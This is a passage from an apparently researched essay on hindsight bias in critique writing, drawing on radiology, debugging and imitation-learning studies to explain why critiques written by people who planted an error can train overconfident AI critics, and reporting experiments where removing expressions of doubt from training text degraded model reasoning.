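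Radiologists are trained experts, and their judgements in hindsight can have real consequences, since courts sometimes ask one radiologist whether another should have seen a tumour. *Visual hindsight bias for abnormal mammograms in radiologists* (Schill, Gray and Brady, 2023) mentions a lung cancer screening programme in which two or three physicians had initially judged a set of cases to be normal. In 82% of those cases, the tumour was later found to be "visible in retrospect", sometimes on images taken years before the diagnosis. These tumours were on the images, but a careful reader would not necessarily have found them.

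Chen, Littlefair and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of visual hindsight bias on radiologist perception*, gave 16 radiologists 15 chest images, each with a single nodule. The radiologists first reduced the blur until they could detect the nodule, then increased it until the nodule was no longer visible. The two settings differed significantly, and the difference was greater for less conspicuous nodules. Experienced and less experienced radiologists did not differ significantly. Schill and colleagues point out that this method can't show whether the radiologists saw more or judged differently. A person who turns up the blur slowly may keep reporting a nodule just because they were already reporting one.

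They designed their own experiment to rule this out. Thirty-four radiologists, who read an average of 2,100 mammograms a year, viewed images for three seconds each and rated how sure they were that the abnormality was a mass or a calcification (a calcium deposit). Each image appeared at five levels of visual noise. The clear versions came first in some blocks, and the noisiest came first in others. Six different images appeared in random order at each level, so a radiologist couldn't simply repeat the previous answer.

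The radiologists did better on the noisiest versions if they had started with the clear ones, with an area under the curve of 0.60, compared with 0.55 if they had started with the noisy ones. The area under the curve is the probability that a radiologist rates a randomly chosen mass as more mass-like than a randomly chosen calcification, so 0.5 is chance. Performance was poor in both conditions, and there was no overall advantage across all noise levels. But the result indicates that prior knowledge can change what an expert is able to make out, as well as what they say about it afterwards.

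An informed writer may likewise notice a real feature of an answer that a blind reader, or a critic trained on the critique, would miss. But the experiment can't show how foreknowledge affects detection, because every mammogram was abnormal, the radiologists knew this, and they only had to name the type of abnormality.

### Why knowing the answer changes judgment

Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms, and Blank and colleagues conclude that no single theory covers all the findings. According to one group of theories, people who learn an answer then recall their thoughts that agree with it more easily than those that don't, and they reconstruct their earlier opinion from this biased sample. This could affect a reviewer who examined an answer blind and later saw the solution. It can't explain much about someone who inserted an error, because that person has never read the altered answer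 without knowing about the error and so has no earlier opinion to recall.

A second explanation is sense-making. *I knew it all along* (von der Beck, 2018) describes a theory in which people who learn an outcome start searching for its causes. They favour facts that fit the outcome and give them more weight, and the resulting story makes the outcome look inevitable. When people can't find a satisfying explanation, the bias doesn't appear. Bugs usually have a clear explanation once someone knows what they are, so on this theory they should be especially likely to seem obvious afterwards.

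The third mechanism is judging a task's difficulty by one's own ease. A person who has seen the clear photograph recognizes the blurred one with little effort, and takes this as a sign that the picture is easy for everyone. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that seeing a clear photograph biased people more than reading a sentence with the same information. It also fits the anagram experiments, in which people who had the solution could not use their own struggle to judge how hard the problem was.

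Fischhoff suggested that people who know an outcome may reason backwards from it to the earlier situation, much as one can solve a maze by starting at the exit. They find a correct path, but never come across the turnings where someone starting at the entrance would get lost. This also describes critique writers well when they already know the error.

Some of what researchers measure as hindsight bias may be a side effect of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes experiments in which people estimated values for objects and then learned some of the true values. Their memories of their own estimates shifted toward the true values, and their estimates for new objects improved. Someone who studies many explained errors may therefore get better at finding others but forget how hard the first ones were to find.

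Even an uncertain belief about the answer can distort people's memory of their earlier judgments. In March 2014, days after Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared, von der Beck asked people how likely they thought various explanations were. A year later nobody had found the plane, but opinion had moved toward a technical failure. The 42 participants who gave their current view raised its probability from 20% to 50%. Another 58 tried to recall their 2014 estimates. They had given it 21%, but now believed they had given it 41%. In a follow-up experiment about a missing ferry, a conjecture about the cause distorted memory about as much as definite knowledge of it.

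This somewhat weakens the contrast between informed and blind critiques. Once a blind reviewer has settled on a theory about an error, rightly or wrongly, they may write the explanation as though the answer had pointed to it from the start. Starting the search blind may therefore not be enough if the reviewer writes the critique only after the search is over.

### Warnings and other remedies

Telling people to ignore the answer has usually failed to reduce its influence. It made no significant difference in Fischhoff's second and third experiments. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in studies that didn't. Wu and colleagues report that explaining the bias to people and asking them to avoid it didn't help in several experiments, including the one with celebrities' faces. They also report that repeated tests with feedback didn't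 reduce it significantly. Hinds's experts also resisted techniques meant to correct their predictions.

The chest-image study is the main evidence on the other side. After their first session, the radiologists learned about hindsight bias and repeated the task with instructions to counteract it. The difference between their two settings was no longer significant (*p* = 0.97, compared with 0.02 before). Chen and colleagues concluded that radiologists could compensate for the bias once they took it into account.

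This evidence has limits. The radiologists saw the same images again, so they already knew about the nodules when they reduced the blur the second time. That session had no truly uninformed condition, which could have narrowed the gap even without the warning. Schill and colleagues add that the radiologists may have adjusted their answers to what they thought the researchers wanted. No separate group repeated the task without a warning, as far as the published summary of the design shows.

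Asking people to think of other ways things could have turned out has had mixed results. Wu and colleagues counted 18 questions across five studies, and the exercise significantly reduced the bias on ten and increased it on two. One explanation for the increases is that people who struggle to think of alternatives take the difficulty as proof that there weren't any. The most reliable method is to convince people that the outcome they heard about was false, which is of little use to someone who has to explain a real error.

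Giving people evidence of an uninformed view seems more promising than asking them to imagine one. In a small study that Wu and colleagues cite, people were less biased when they had a written record of what they had thought beforehand. In their own final experiment, Wu and colleagues used an eye tracker to record where people looked while trying to make out a blurred photograph, then showed these gaze patterns to evaluators who knew the answer. The evaluators' estimates became less biased.

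By analogy, seeing a blind reviewer's failed attempts would probably help an informed writer more than being told to write as if they had found the error themselves. For `last_k_mean`, the writer would learn that a competent reader first suspected the slice, and the writer could then explain why the slice is correct. None of these studies tested this with critiques, and the writer would still have to choose to include what they learned.

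### From judgments to written text

In nearly all of these experiments, participants made a judgment, such as a probability, a time or a level of blur. One of von der Beck's experiments comes closer to critique writing because it examined what people wrote. She gave 176 participants the same eleven short newspaper articles about a fictitious dam in Spain. Half also learned that the dam had collapsed. Everyone then wrote an encyclopedia article about the dam, alone or with others, following Wikipedia's rules on neutrality and verifiable sources.

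Three raters who didn't know which writers were informed scored how strongly each article suggested that a disaster was likely, inevitable and foreseeable. On a scale from 1 to 5, the articles by informed writers averaged 2.49 and the others 1.92, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The articles' scores were related to their writers' own judgments of how likely and inevitable the collapse had been. Working together made no significant difference. Part of the gap may come from informed writers simply mentioning the collapse, which they could do without distorting anything.

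In another experiment, von der Beck tested whether such a text affects its readers. Some people learned about an accident at a Russian power station, and others also read a Wikipedia article about it that earlier research had judged to be biased. Those who read the article considered the accident more inevitable. The differences in perceived likelihood and foreseeability were in the same direction but were not significant. Written text can evidently pass some of this bias from writer to reader, but a critic's task is closer to learning to predict the next accident than to forming an opinion about one event, as these readers did.

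The distortion isn't inevitable. Oeberst, von der Beck and Cress (2020) report that Wikipedia "outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias", and the earlier research had found distortions in only a few articles, mainly about disasters. Many editors can revise a Wikipedia article over several years, whereas one contractor typically writes a critique in a single sitting.

Applying this research to critiques of code or mathematics therefore requires an inference. The experiments make it plausible that informed writers will overestimate how visible an error is, concentrate on the facts that fit it and leave out the suspicions that someone searching for it would have had to reject. But misjudging how hard an error is to find may not change the wording of the critique. A contractor might wrongly believe that anyone would notice `len(xs)` and still write the same correct sentence about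 it as a reviewer who needed twenty minutes to find it.

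## How an explanation written afterwards differs from a record of the search

An inserter and a blind reviewer can write the same sentence about `len(xs)`, so any difference between their critiques lies in the rest of the text. The blind reviewer of `last_k_mean` kept notes on the search, while the inserter had no search to record. But a blind reviewer may also leave out such notes, because a finished review normally gives only the problem and why it is a problem. Search notes can therefore be missing because the writer already knew the error or because finished reviews usually omit them, and it is easy to mistake one cause for the other.

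### Discovery and justification

The usual terms for this difference come from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's *Experience and Prediction* (1938), which separates the context of discovery, or how a thinker finds a theorem, from the context of justification, or how he presents it to the public. Psychologists study how someone came by an idea, while philosophers of knowledge ask whether the reasons support it. On this view, a critique is sound if its reasons hold, whether its writer found the error after an hour's work, guessed it or planted it.

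In *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, the biologist Peter Medawar (1964) accepted that papers report their facts honestly but complained that they misrepresent the thinking behind the work. The usual paper presents its observations first, as though the scientist had gathered them without expectations, and gives the conclusions at the end. Medawar argued that research actually starts with a guess, which determines which observations are relevant and which experiments are worth doing. There is no logical method for producing the guess, although scientists can test it rigorously. He wanted papers to open with the discussion, so that readers would know what the scientist had expected.

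Medawar made an exception for deduction, in which the steps that lead someone to a theorem can also prove it. Finding a bug is sometimes like this. When the blind reviewer worked through `[1,2,3]` with `k=2` and got 1.67, the test both revealed the error and proved it. The reviewer's suspicion about the slice was a guess, and deleting it would not weaken the proof. But someone learning to find bugs would lose an example of how a competent reader chooses what to suspect and then drops the suspicion.

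### Why psychologists record people while they work

A think-aloud protocol is a record of the thoughts a person voices while working on a task. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that such records are generally trustworthy. People who only voice their thoughts may work more slowly, but they mostly approach the task in the same way. Asking them to justify each step can change their approach, because they start thinking about things they would otherwise have ignored. Once the task is over, they have forgotten many of their passing thoughts, and they fill the gaps with whatever seems reasonable given the result. Ericsson and Simon accepted reports given immediately after a short task but trusted later ones less.

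By this standard, the explanations that OpenAI's contractors wrote for CriticGPT were weaker than late recollections, because the contractors had never searched for the bug.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson were more pessimistic about people's access to their own thinking. Their *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) discusses an experiment by Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at the same time. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier set a cord swinging by brushing against it as if by accident, and many of them soon found the answer. When he asked how they had thought of it, fewer than a third of them mentioned the swinging cord. Some had also seen a useless hint beforehand, and they credited that instead.

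The two positions are more compatible than they look, because Ericsson and Simon defended reports of what a person was attending to, while Nisbett and Wilson mostly examined people's accounts of what had caused their behaviour. A blind reviewer can probably report accurately that they checked the slice before the denominator, but their account of why the slice looked suspicious may be partly invented, even if they give it at the time. In critique data, the list of places inspected and tests run is therefore more dependable than the reviewer's stated reasons for choosing them.

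### What programmers do before they find a bug

The most detailed record of such a search comes from Vessey (1985). In *Expertise in debugging computer programs*, she recorded 16 professional programmers thinking aloud as they looked for a bug in a COBOL program that printed sales reports. She preferred speech to eye movements because eye movements show what a person looked at, but not whether they used it.

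In the correct report, the numbers of the branch, the salesperson and the customer appear only when they change. The program tracks changes with flags, which it resets after printing. Vessey deleted the line that reset one of these flags, so numbers repeated on lines where they should have been blank. Half the programmers received a version with a broken branch flag, and the other half received one with a broken customer flag. All of them had the program, some input data, and both the correct and the faulty output.

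The programmers therefore knew that there was a bug and could see its symptoms, and they only had to find the cause. Even with this foreknowledge, they made many wrong guesses. Nine of them stated a total of 19 hypotheses, only two of which named the flags, and both of those came from the same person. Nine of the hypotheses were that the program failed to blank out the print line between records. That failure would also make numbers repeat, but everywhere, not just in places as in the faulty report.

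Five of the programmers announced wrong repairs, eight in all, and had to resume the search when Vessey told them that they had not found the bug. Others found it without ever stating the right hypothesis. Programmers voiced some suspicions only when rejecting them, in remarks such as "therefore that cannot be the problem". An explanation written afterwards could omit all of this and say only that the program never resets the flag. A reader would not learn from it that more programmers had suspected the print line.

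The programmers also differed in where they looked. Seven read the main parts of the program in the order of the listing, six followed the order in which the program runs, one followed no clear pattern, and two went directly to the part they suspected, which was the right one. One of these two found the bug by reading only that part, then worked backwards through the listing to confirm it. Another programmer found the bug in 13 and a half minutes and took a further 25 to satisfy himself that he was right, which someone who had deleted the line would have had no reason to do.

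Vessey concluded that good debuggers were less committed to their hypotheses, rather than better at guessing. The four programmers who stuck with an early theory were all among those she classed as novices. This finding calls for some caution, because she used the same recordings to class programmers as experts or novices by how smoothly they searched, and people who chase a wrong theory tend to search less smoothly. Managers' assessments agreed with her classification for only 10 of the 16 programmers.

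A 2020 experiment suggests that instruction can change how programmers search for a bug. According to LaToza (2023), 14 programmers chose their own approach to a debugging task. Nine followed the program forward from where it began processing its input, four changed suspicious lines to see what happened, and only two worked backwards from the faulty output (the counts overlap slightly). Among 14 programmers who received a written strategy, 11 worked backwards and none used either of the other approaches.

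How people debug also depends on whether they wrote the code. Michaeli and Romeike (2019) note that debugging studies usually give people unfamiliar code, which makes understanding it a larger part of the task. They cite 1987 experiments by Irvin Katz and John Anderson, in which students learning LISP used different strategies on their own programs and on other people's. An AI critic normally reviews work it did not write. Someone who inserts an error is between an author and an outside reviewer, because they may not know the whole program well but know exactly which line they changed and how.

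### What an informed critique is likely to leave out

These studies suggest five differences between the record of a blind search and a typical informed critique.

| | Record of a blind search | Informed critique |
|---|---|---|
| Order of inspection | Follows the listing, the order of execution or a hunch | Goes straight to the error |
| Rejected suspects | Often several, some of them plausible | Few or none |
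| Tests | Include some that pass or mislead | Perhaps one that exposes the error |
| Stated doubt | Rises and falls during the search | Low throughout |
| Nothing found | A possible result, and a common one where errors are rare | Impossible for someone who has just inserted an error |

Most of the measurements concern the middle column. Vessey and LaToza recorded the order of search, and Vessey also counted the suspects that programmers voiced and the wrong repairs they made. There is less evidence on tests. In *Debugging*, Fitzgerald, Lewandowski and colleagues repeated a modified version of Katz and Anderson's work with novice Java programmers. According to Michaeli and Romeike's summary, strong and weak debuggers differed in how efficiently they applied their strategies, for example in where they put print statements and what they printed. A critique that reports only the successful test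 does not show this skill.

The closest measurements of stated doubt come from reasoning written by models, which expresses less uncertainty when the model has more information. The row on finding nothing needs no experiment because it follows from the inserter's task. The right-hand column is mostly a prediction, since none of these studies compared informed and blind critiques of the same errors. The amount left out may also be smaller than the table suggests if the blind reviewer submits a tidy summary instead of notes.

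The searches by Vessey's programmers are an imperfect guide to blind review, because a debugger starts from a symptom, such as a number that repeats, while a code reviewer often has no symptom and no assurance that anything is wrong. The programmers were unsure where the bug was and what it was, but they never had to decide whether to stop and report that the program was fine. A blind reviewer would also have to make that decision.

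### Thirty percent more reasons

Foreknowledge can also add material to an explanation. In 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington compared people who imagined that an event had certainly happened with people who considered that it might happen. According to Collins, in *The premortem*, the first group gave about 30% more reasons for the event. The experimenters did not assess the quality of the reasons.

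The result is better known in a distorted form. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein introduced the premortem, an exercise in which a team supposes that its project has failed and lists the causes. He wrote that imagining an event as having already occurred "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". But Mitchell and her colleagues counted reasons, and the count can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose someone lists ten reasons and four are right, a precision of 40%. If certainty about the outcome leads them to add three wrong ones, the list grows by 30% but precision drops to 31%.

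Fischhoff's informed students also gave more reasons, but the contractors in the CriticGPT data wrote much shorter critiques than the models did. The contractors were describing one bug they had planted, while the models were looking for anything wrong with the code. Length is therefore a poor sign of whether a critique's writer had foreknowledge.

Later premortem studies better support the idea that assuming a failure helps people find real problems. Collins describes an experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016) in which teams drawn from 101 experienced programme managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo, using either brainstorming or a premortem. Judges rated the risks for creativity and plausibility, and the premortem teams found significantly more that scored well on both. They were also better at finding the hard-to-predict risks that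 people had missed in the real case behind the exercise. This supports telling a critique writer that an error exists. But Collins does not report how many risks were implausible or never materialized, which would correspond to false alarms, and something had gone wrong in the real case.

Imagining a failure can also change which causes people name. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi (2021) found that people who imagined their own failure became less overconfident but blamed the failure more on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, than on their own skill or effort. The premise that they had failed gave them no information about why, and they seem to have supplied the causes they preferred.

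*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of experiments, reports that people became more confident that a possibility was true after explaining or imagining it. The proposed reason is that they temporarily assume the possibility is true and ask how well it would account for the evidence. An inserter already knows the error is there, so explaining it can add little confidence, but a blind reviewer who starts writing up a weak suspicion may convince themselves it is right. This seems a good reason to ask blind reviewers for a verdict and a confidence level before they write their explanation.

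### Whether a critic needs the search

One reason to leave the search out of a critique is that the developer who receives it wants to know what is wrong and how to check it. An account of the slice that turned out to be fine takes time to read. In the formula that Trębacz and colleagues use, this increases *V*, the effort of checking a report, without making the report more likely to be right.

Search records may also be poor examples to imitate. Nearly a third of Vessey's programmers announced a wrong repair, and a careful look at the output would have refuted their favourite theory. A critic that copied such records might learn to produce convincing hesitation along with the same mistakes. It also may not need to copy a search to conduct one. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, so a developer can reward correct final critiques and let the model discover how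 to search. A critique written with knowledge of the error then serves as an answer key, which is close to how OpenAI used the known bugs for CriticGPT.

The opposite case is that a language model writes one token at a time, and each token can draw on everything already written. A critic that first works through `[1,2,3]` can use the wrong result to identify the denominator as the error, but a critic trained to open with "The function divides by `len(xs)`" must choose the location before it has written any working. The step-by-step comments in Tang and colleagues' data let the critic write more before locating the error, but the model that wrote them had already studied a reference solution. The comments follow the order of a search but contain few of the suspicions that someone searching would raise and reject.

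Katz and Anderson found that students could usually fix a bug once they had located it, but had trouble finding the faulty line. An informed critique explains the faulty line but not how to find it, so it may teach the easier half of the job. However, the students' search strategy affected which lines they examined but made little difference to how well they judged a chosen line. If the same holds for models, a critic with good judgement could do without a search strategy as long as it can examine every line.

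How much a critic needs the search therefore probably depends on the size of the work and on whether the critic can search somewhere other than in the critique itself. Only one line matters in `last_k_mean`, so a critic that judges lines well will find the error without a search strategy. A pull request that changes forty files has far more places to look, and a critic will find some of its errors only by comparing two files. The developer may still want to read only a short critique, but the critic has to decide which files to compare before it can write one.

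## What a model learns by imitating a writer who can see the answer

When a developer trains a critic on informed critiques, the critic learns to imitate text that depended on knowledge missing from its input. Robotics researchers met this problem earlier, because a teacher with a full map is often easier to build than one that sees only what the robot's camera shows. They call the extra knowledge privileged information, and they call the loss that arises when a student copies a teacher who uses it the imitation gap. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) connects this older work to language models that learn from a better-informed copy of themselves. The same mathematics applies to critics trained on informed critiques.

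### The best that imitation can do

Let *x* be what the critic sees (the task and the answer), *z* what only the writer knows, such as which line is faulty, and *c* the critique. Training minimizes the average of −log *q*(*c*|*x*), where *q* is the probability that the critic gives to the critique in the data. For any given *x*, this average equals

$$H\big(p(c\mid x)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(c\mid x)\,\|\,q(c\mid x)\big)$$

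where *p* stands for the frequencies in the training data. The first term measures how much the critiques vary among examples that look the same to the critic, and training can't change it. The second measures how far the critic's probabilities are from the frequencies in the data, and it is zero only when they match. So the best possible imitator is

$$p(c\mid x) = \sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(c\mid x,z)$$

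Such a critic guesses the hidden fact, choosing each possibility with the correct probability, then writes what an informed writer would have written if the guess were true. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) proved the equivalent result for agents that choose actions in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because the critic's behavior is already optimal for imitation.

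The gap can also be zero. According to *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026), this happens whenever the teacher's extra knowledge doesn't affect its actions once the student's view is known. The gap is irreducible when the teacher acts differently in two situations that look identical to the student.

Bugs rarely fit that second description exactly. Two identical functions written for the same task have the same bug, so a reader with unlimited time could work out *z* from *x*. In practice, a critic has to name a line after limited computation, so *p*(*z*|*x*) is best read as the probabilities it can work out by then. Some facts, such as what `last_k_mean` should return when `k=0`, are missing from *x*, so the critic couldn't recover them even with unlimited time.

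### A hidden door and a tiger

Weihs and colleagues illustrate the gap with a room that has *N* doors. The first door needs a long code and has a reward of 1 behind it. The others open freely. One of them, chosen at random each time, hides a reward of 2, and the rest a penalty of 2. The teacher knows which door is the good one and always opens it. The student doesn't know, so copying the teacher means opening one of the free doors at random, for an average return of

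$$-2\,\frac{N-3}{N-1}$$

With four doors this is −0.67. A student who ignored the teacher and learned the code would earn 1 every time. But the teacher never uses the code, so the demonstrations give the student no reason to try it. Later practice with rewards may not fix this, since the student would have to unlearn its habit and then discover the code by chance.

A second example, from *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024), is closer to reviewing. It adapts a classic problem with gold behind one door and a tiger behind the other. The reward is 10 for finding the gold, −100 for meeting the tiger and −1 for listening at the doors first. An expert who knows the tiger's location never listens. To a student who naively copies the expert, the expert seems to choose at random, so the student does the same and never learns that listening is possible.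 Ignoring any discount for delay, this student averages −45, while one who listened first would earn about 9 if listening always revealed the tiger.

For `last_k_mean`, running the function on `[1,2,3]` with `k=2` is the equivalent of listening. The blind reviewer needed that test to find the bug, but the person who planted the bug already knew where it was.

Weihs and colleagues address this by training a second student purely by imitation, to find where copying the teacher works. Where this second student can confidently reproduce the teacher's choices, the main student imitates the teacher, and elsewhere the main student learns from rewards. They also found that students did better with teachers whose view was closest to their own, which is a reason to prefer critique writers who know less about the error in advance.

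### Three suspect lines

Suppose that a critic has narrowed an error down to three lines, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Every critique in its training data names one line and says flatly what is wrong with it. The best imitator then names the first line in 50% of its critiques, the second in 30% and the third in 20%. It is right with probability

$$0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$$

A critic that always picks the likeliest line is right with probability 0.5. Both sound certain every time.

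In this example, the model names each line about as often as that line is wrong, but it words every critique as a certainty. Someone who sampled a hundred critiques of the same answer would find about fifty that named the first line and thirty that named the second, and could estimate the odds from those counts. A developer who receives a single critique can't. A critique saying that the first line is most likely wrong and the second is worth checking would be more useful, but nobody who knew the error would write that, so the best imitator gives it a probability of zero.

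Blind critiques don't necessarily solve this problem. A blind reviewer who thinks the error is equally likely to be in either of two lines might pick the first and write about it just as confidently, and the training data would then give the wrong location half the time. Informed critiques at least identify each line as the error as often as it really is.

Foreknowledge can also affect how often a critic reports an error. Suppose half of a set of difficult answers are correct and half have a bug too subtle for the critic to detect. Informed writers report every bug, so the best imitator reports an error in half of the answers, chosen at random, and half of those reports are false alarms. If blind reviewers had written the critiques and found one bug in five, the imitator would report an error in a tenth of the answers. Half of its reports would still be false alarms, but it would make only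 a fifth as many. A critic trained on the blind reviews that always gave the most likely verdict would report no errors. Errors are equally common in both data sets, so the difference comes entirely from what the writers knew.

### Taking one's own assertion as evidence

What the critic writes after its guess poses a further risk, which *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains using two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time, and a model learns from records of this. When it watches the expert, the model can correctly infer that whichever box the expert chooses contains the prize.

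The trouble starts when the model chooses a box itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks at random. If it then treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it concludes that the prize must be there:

$$P(\text{prize}\mid a) = 1 \qquad\text{but}\qquad P(\text{prize}\mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The "do" marks an action that the model took without knowing what the expert knows, so the action is not evidence about the boxes. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake of treating it as evidence a self-delusion. Language models are prone to it because they treat their own earlier words like words from someone better informed.

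Ortega and colleagues don't discuss critiques, but their argument extends to them easily. In the training data, whenever a critique named the second line, that line was faulty. So once the critic has written "the second line", the data imply that the line is certainly wrong, although the evidence still supports a probability of only 0.3. The critic will then most likely explain what is wrong with the line. A wrong guess may therefore come with a fluent, specific justification, which makes it harder for a reader to dismiss.

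In a small simulation, Ortega and colleagues had a model imitate a player of five slot machines who knew which one paid best. When the model counted its own past choices as evidence, it often settled on a wrong machine. In one run, it played the third machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times, though the first machine was the best. When they corrected the model so that it no longer counted its choices as evidence, it tried several machines and found the best one.

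Their remedy requires a live teacher. After the student acts, the teacher shows what it would have done at that point, including after a mistake. A fixed set of demonstrations can't provide this, because none of them continues from a mistaken choice. Informed critiques have the same limitation. None of them contains a claim that the slice is wrong followed by a retraction, whereas the blind reviewer's notes on `last_k_mean` contain both.

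Ortega and colleagues point out that the risk is smaller where the input reveals the hidden fact clearly enough. A critic that wrongly flags a slice of code can reread one line and find that it is fine, but in a change that spans forty files, the contrary evidence may be in code the critic never rereads.

### Fine-tuning on facts that a model doesn't know

Experiments on factual questions support part of this argument. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of training examples that contained facts the model didn't already know. The model learned these examples much more slowly than the rest. Once it had learned them, it became more likely to make up answers to other questions, in proportion to the number of such examples. If the same is true of critiques, remarks that depend on the writer's foreknowledge will do most of their harm late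 in training, and stopping early may limit it.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers attached to unfamiliar examples in its training data. Changing those training answers to "I don't know" can lead the model to give that answer to other questions too. By analogy, a critic whose hardest training examples all come with confident claims of error will probably make such claims about work it isn't able to judge.

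Later work suggests that such errors are hard to avoid when a model learns new facts. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), models made overconfident wrong predictions as soon as they began to acquire knowledge, and fine-tuning them on new individuals quickly damaged their knowledge of earlier ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

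These studies are only loosely comparable to critiques, because a critic can often deduce a bug from the code, whereas a model that has never encountered someone's birthplace can't deduce it from the question. The studies are most relevant to errors beyond the critic's ability, and less relevant to errors it could have found with more effort.

### Solutions written with the answer in view

The most detailed evidence on copying a better-informed writer comes from *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, which Jeonghye Kim and colleagues released in March 2026. They took 100 mathematics problems that a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, solved between an eighth and half of the time, and had the model solve them with different amounts of help. They then counted how often it used ten words that tend to mark doubt, including "wait", "hmm",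 "maybe" and "check". The last column below shows the number of doubt words divided by the length of the response.

| What the model could see | Accuracy | Length (tokens) | Doubt words per response | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Also a correct solution, without its working | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Also a response written earlier with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
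| Also the full solution, with its working | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

When the model could see the full solution, it was nearly always right and expressed almost no doubt. Part of the drop in doubt comes from shorter responses, but doubt words also became about two-thirds rarer relative to length. In critique data, a reference solution is usually a finished write-up like the one in the second row, which raised accuracy a great deal but left most of the doubt in place. A writer with such a reference may therefore still express a fair amount of uncertainty, unlike one who has just planted the error.

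The team next trained the same model on its own correct responses, 800 written without help and 800 written with the full solution in view. The table gives accuracy in percent on four sets of competition problems. AIME24 and AIME25 are the problems from two years of a hard American competition.

| Model | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
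| After 800 unguided responses | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| After 800 solution-guided responses | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

Every response in both sets reached the right answer, so wrong answers in the data can't have caused the damage. The guided responses moved directly toward a conclusion the writer already had, and the trained model imitated this on problems where it had no solution to follow. The guided responses were also only about a sixth as long as the others, so it is hard to tell from this experiment how much harm came from missing doubt and how much from shorter working.

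### Learning from a better-informed copy

A model can also learn from a better-informed teacher without copying finished text. In on-policy self-distillation, the student model writes its own attempt. A copy of the model that also sees a correct solution then computes the probability of each possible next word at each point in the attempt, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the copy's. Because the student gets feedback on its own attempts, including the wrong ones, this method might seem to answer Ortega and colleagues' objection to fixed demonstrations.

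Kim's team compared one such method, SDPO, with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. GRPO raised the DeepSeek model's AIME24 score from 54.7 to 56.0. SDPO with the full solution lowered it by about 40%, and its AMC23 score by about 15%. Removing the working from the teacher's solution made the drops smaller but didn't eliminate them. Qwen3-8B, another reasoning model, lost 12.1% on AIME24, and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B lost 45.9%.

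The teacher disagreed with the student especially strongly about doubt words. Where the student began with "Hmm", the difference between their probabilities was up to 6.8 times the average. After training, the student expressed less doubt, and its next-word predictions were also less uncertain. Their average entropy fell from 0.378 to 0.248, while GRPO raised it slightly. When the teacher was an updated copy of the student, it became more confident as the student did, which reinforced the effect, and performance fell further than with a fixed teacher.

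One pair of responses shows what was lost. The task was to count the ways of filling a grid of two rows and three columns with digits, so that the two numbers read across add up to 999 and the three numbers read down add up to 99. The model trained with SDPO found that the digits in each column must sum to 9, multiplied 10 × 10 × 10 and answered 1,000. It had worked out that the digits in the top row must sum to 8 but never applied this condition. It checked its reasoning against the example in the problem, which fitted, but this couldn't reveal that it had counted too many grids. The model trained with GRPO applied the condition and reached the correct answer, 45.

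The team tried to make the informed teacher sound less sure by telling it to solve the problem from scratch, in full detail and with as much uncertainty as possible. This raised the number of doubt words per response from 8.8 to 31.4, compared with 182.5 in unguided work, and training on the result still did substantial damage. The teacher followed the instruction only in part, much like people who are told to ignore an outcome they know.

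### What happens when doubt itself is penalized

To test whether the loss of doubt helped cause the decline, Kim's team added a penalty to GRPO for using the ten doubt words, even in correct responses. The model was not shown a solution. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, much as with SDPO but less severely. Suppressing doubt is therefore harmful on its own, although it may not account for all of SDPO's effect. The penalty may also have removed more than expressions of doubt, since a model penalized for writing "check" or "alternatively" may check less and consider fewer alternatives.

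In a companion study, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had five models solve problems without a reference solution, but told them to proceed without expressing uncertainty or doubt. They then trained each model on 800 of its own correct responses. On AIME24, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B fell from 50.0% to 30.0%, and the 32B version fell from 80.0% to 43.3%. The other three models, which were already weak, also fell.

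AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the larger model's drop is from 24 correct answers to 13. The companion study has no matching group trained on 800 ordinary responses, but in the team's other study, the DeepSeek model trained on unguided responses lost less than four points. No writer in this experiment had foreknowledge, so text with the doubt removed can apparently teach bad habits no matter why it was removed. A blind reviewer who tidies up a critique could cause some of the same harm.

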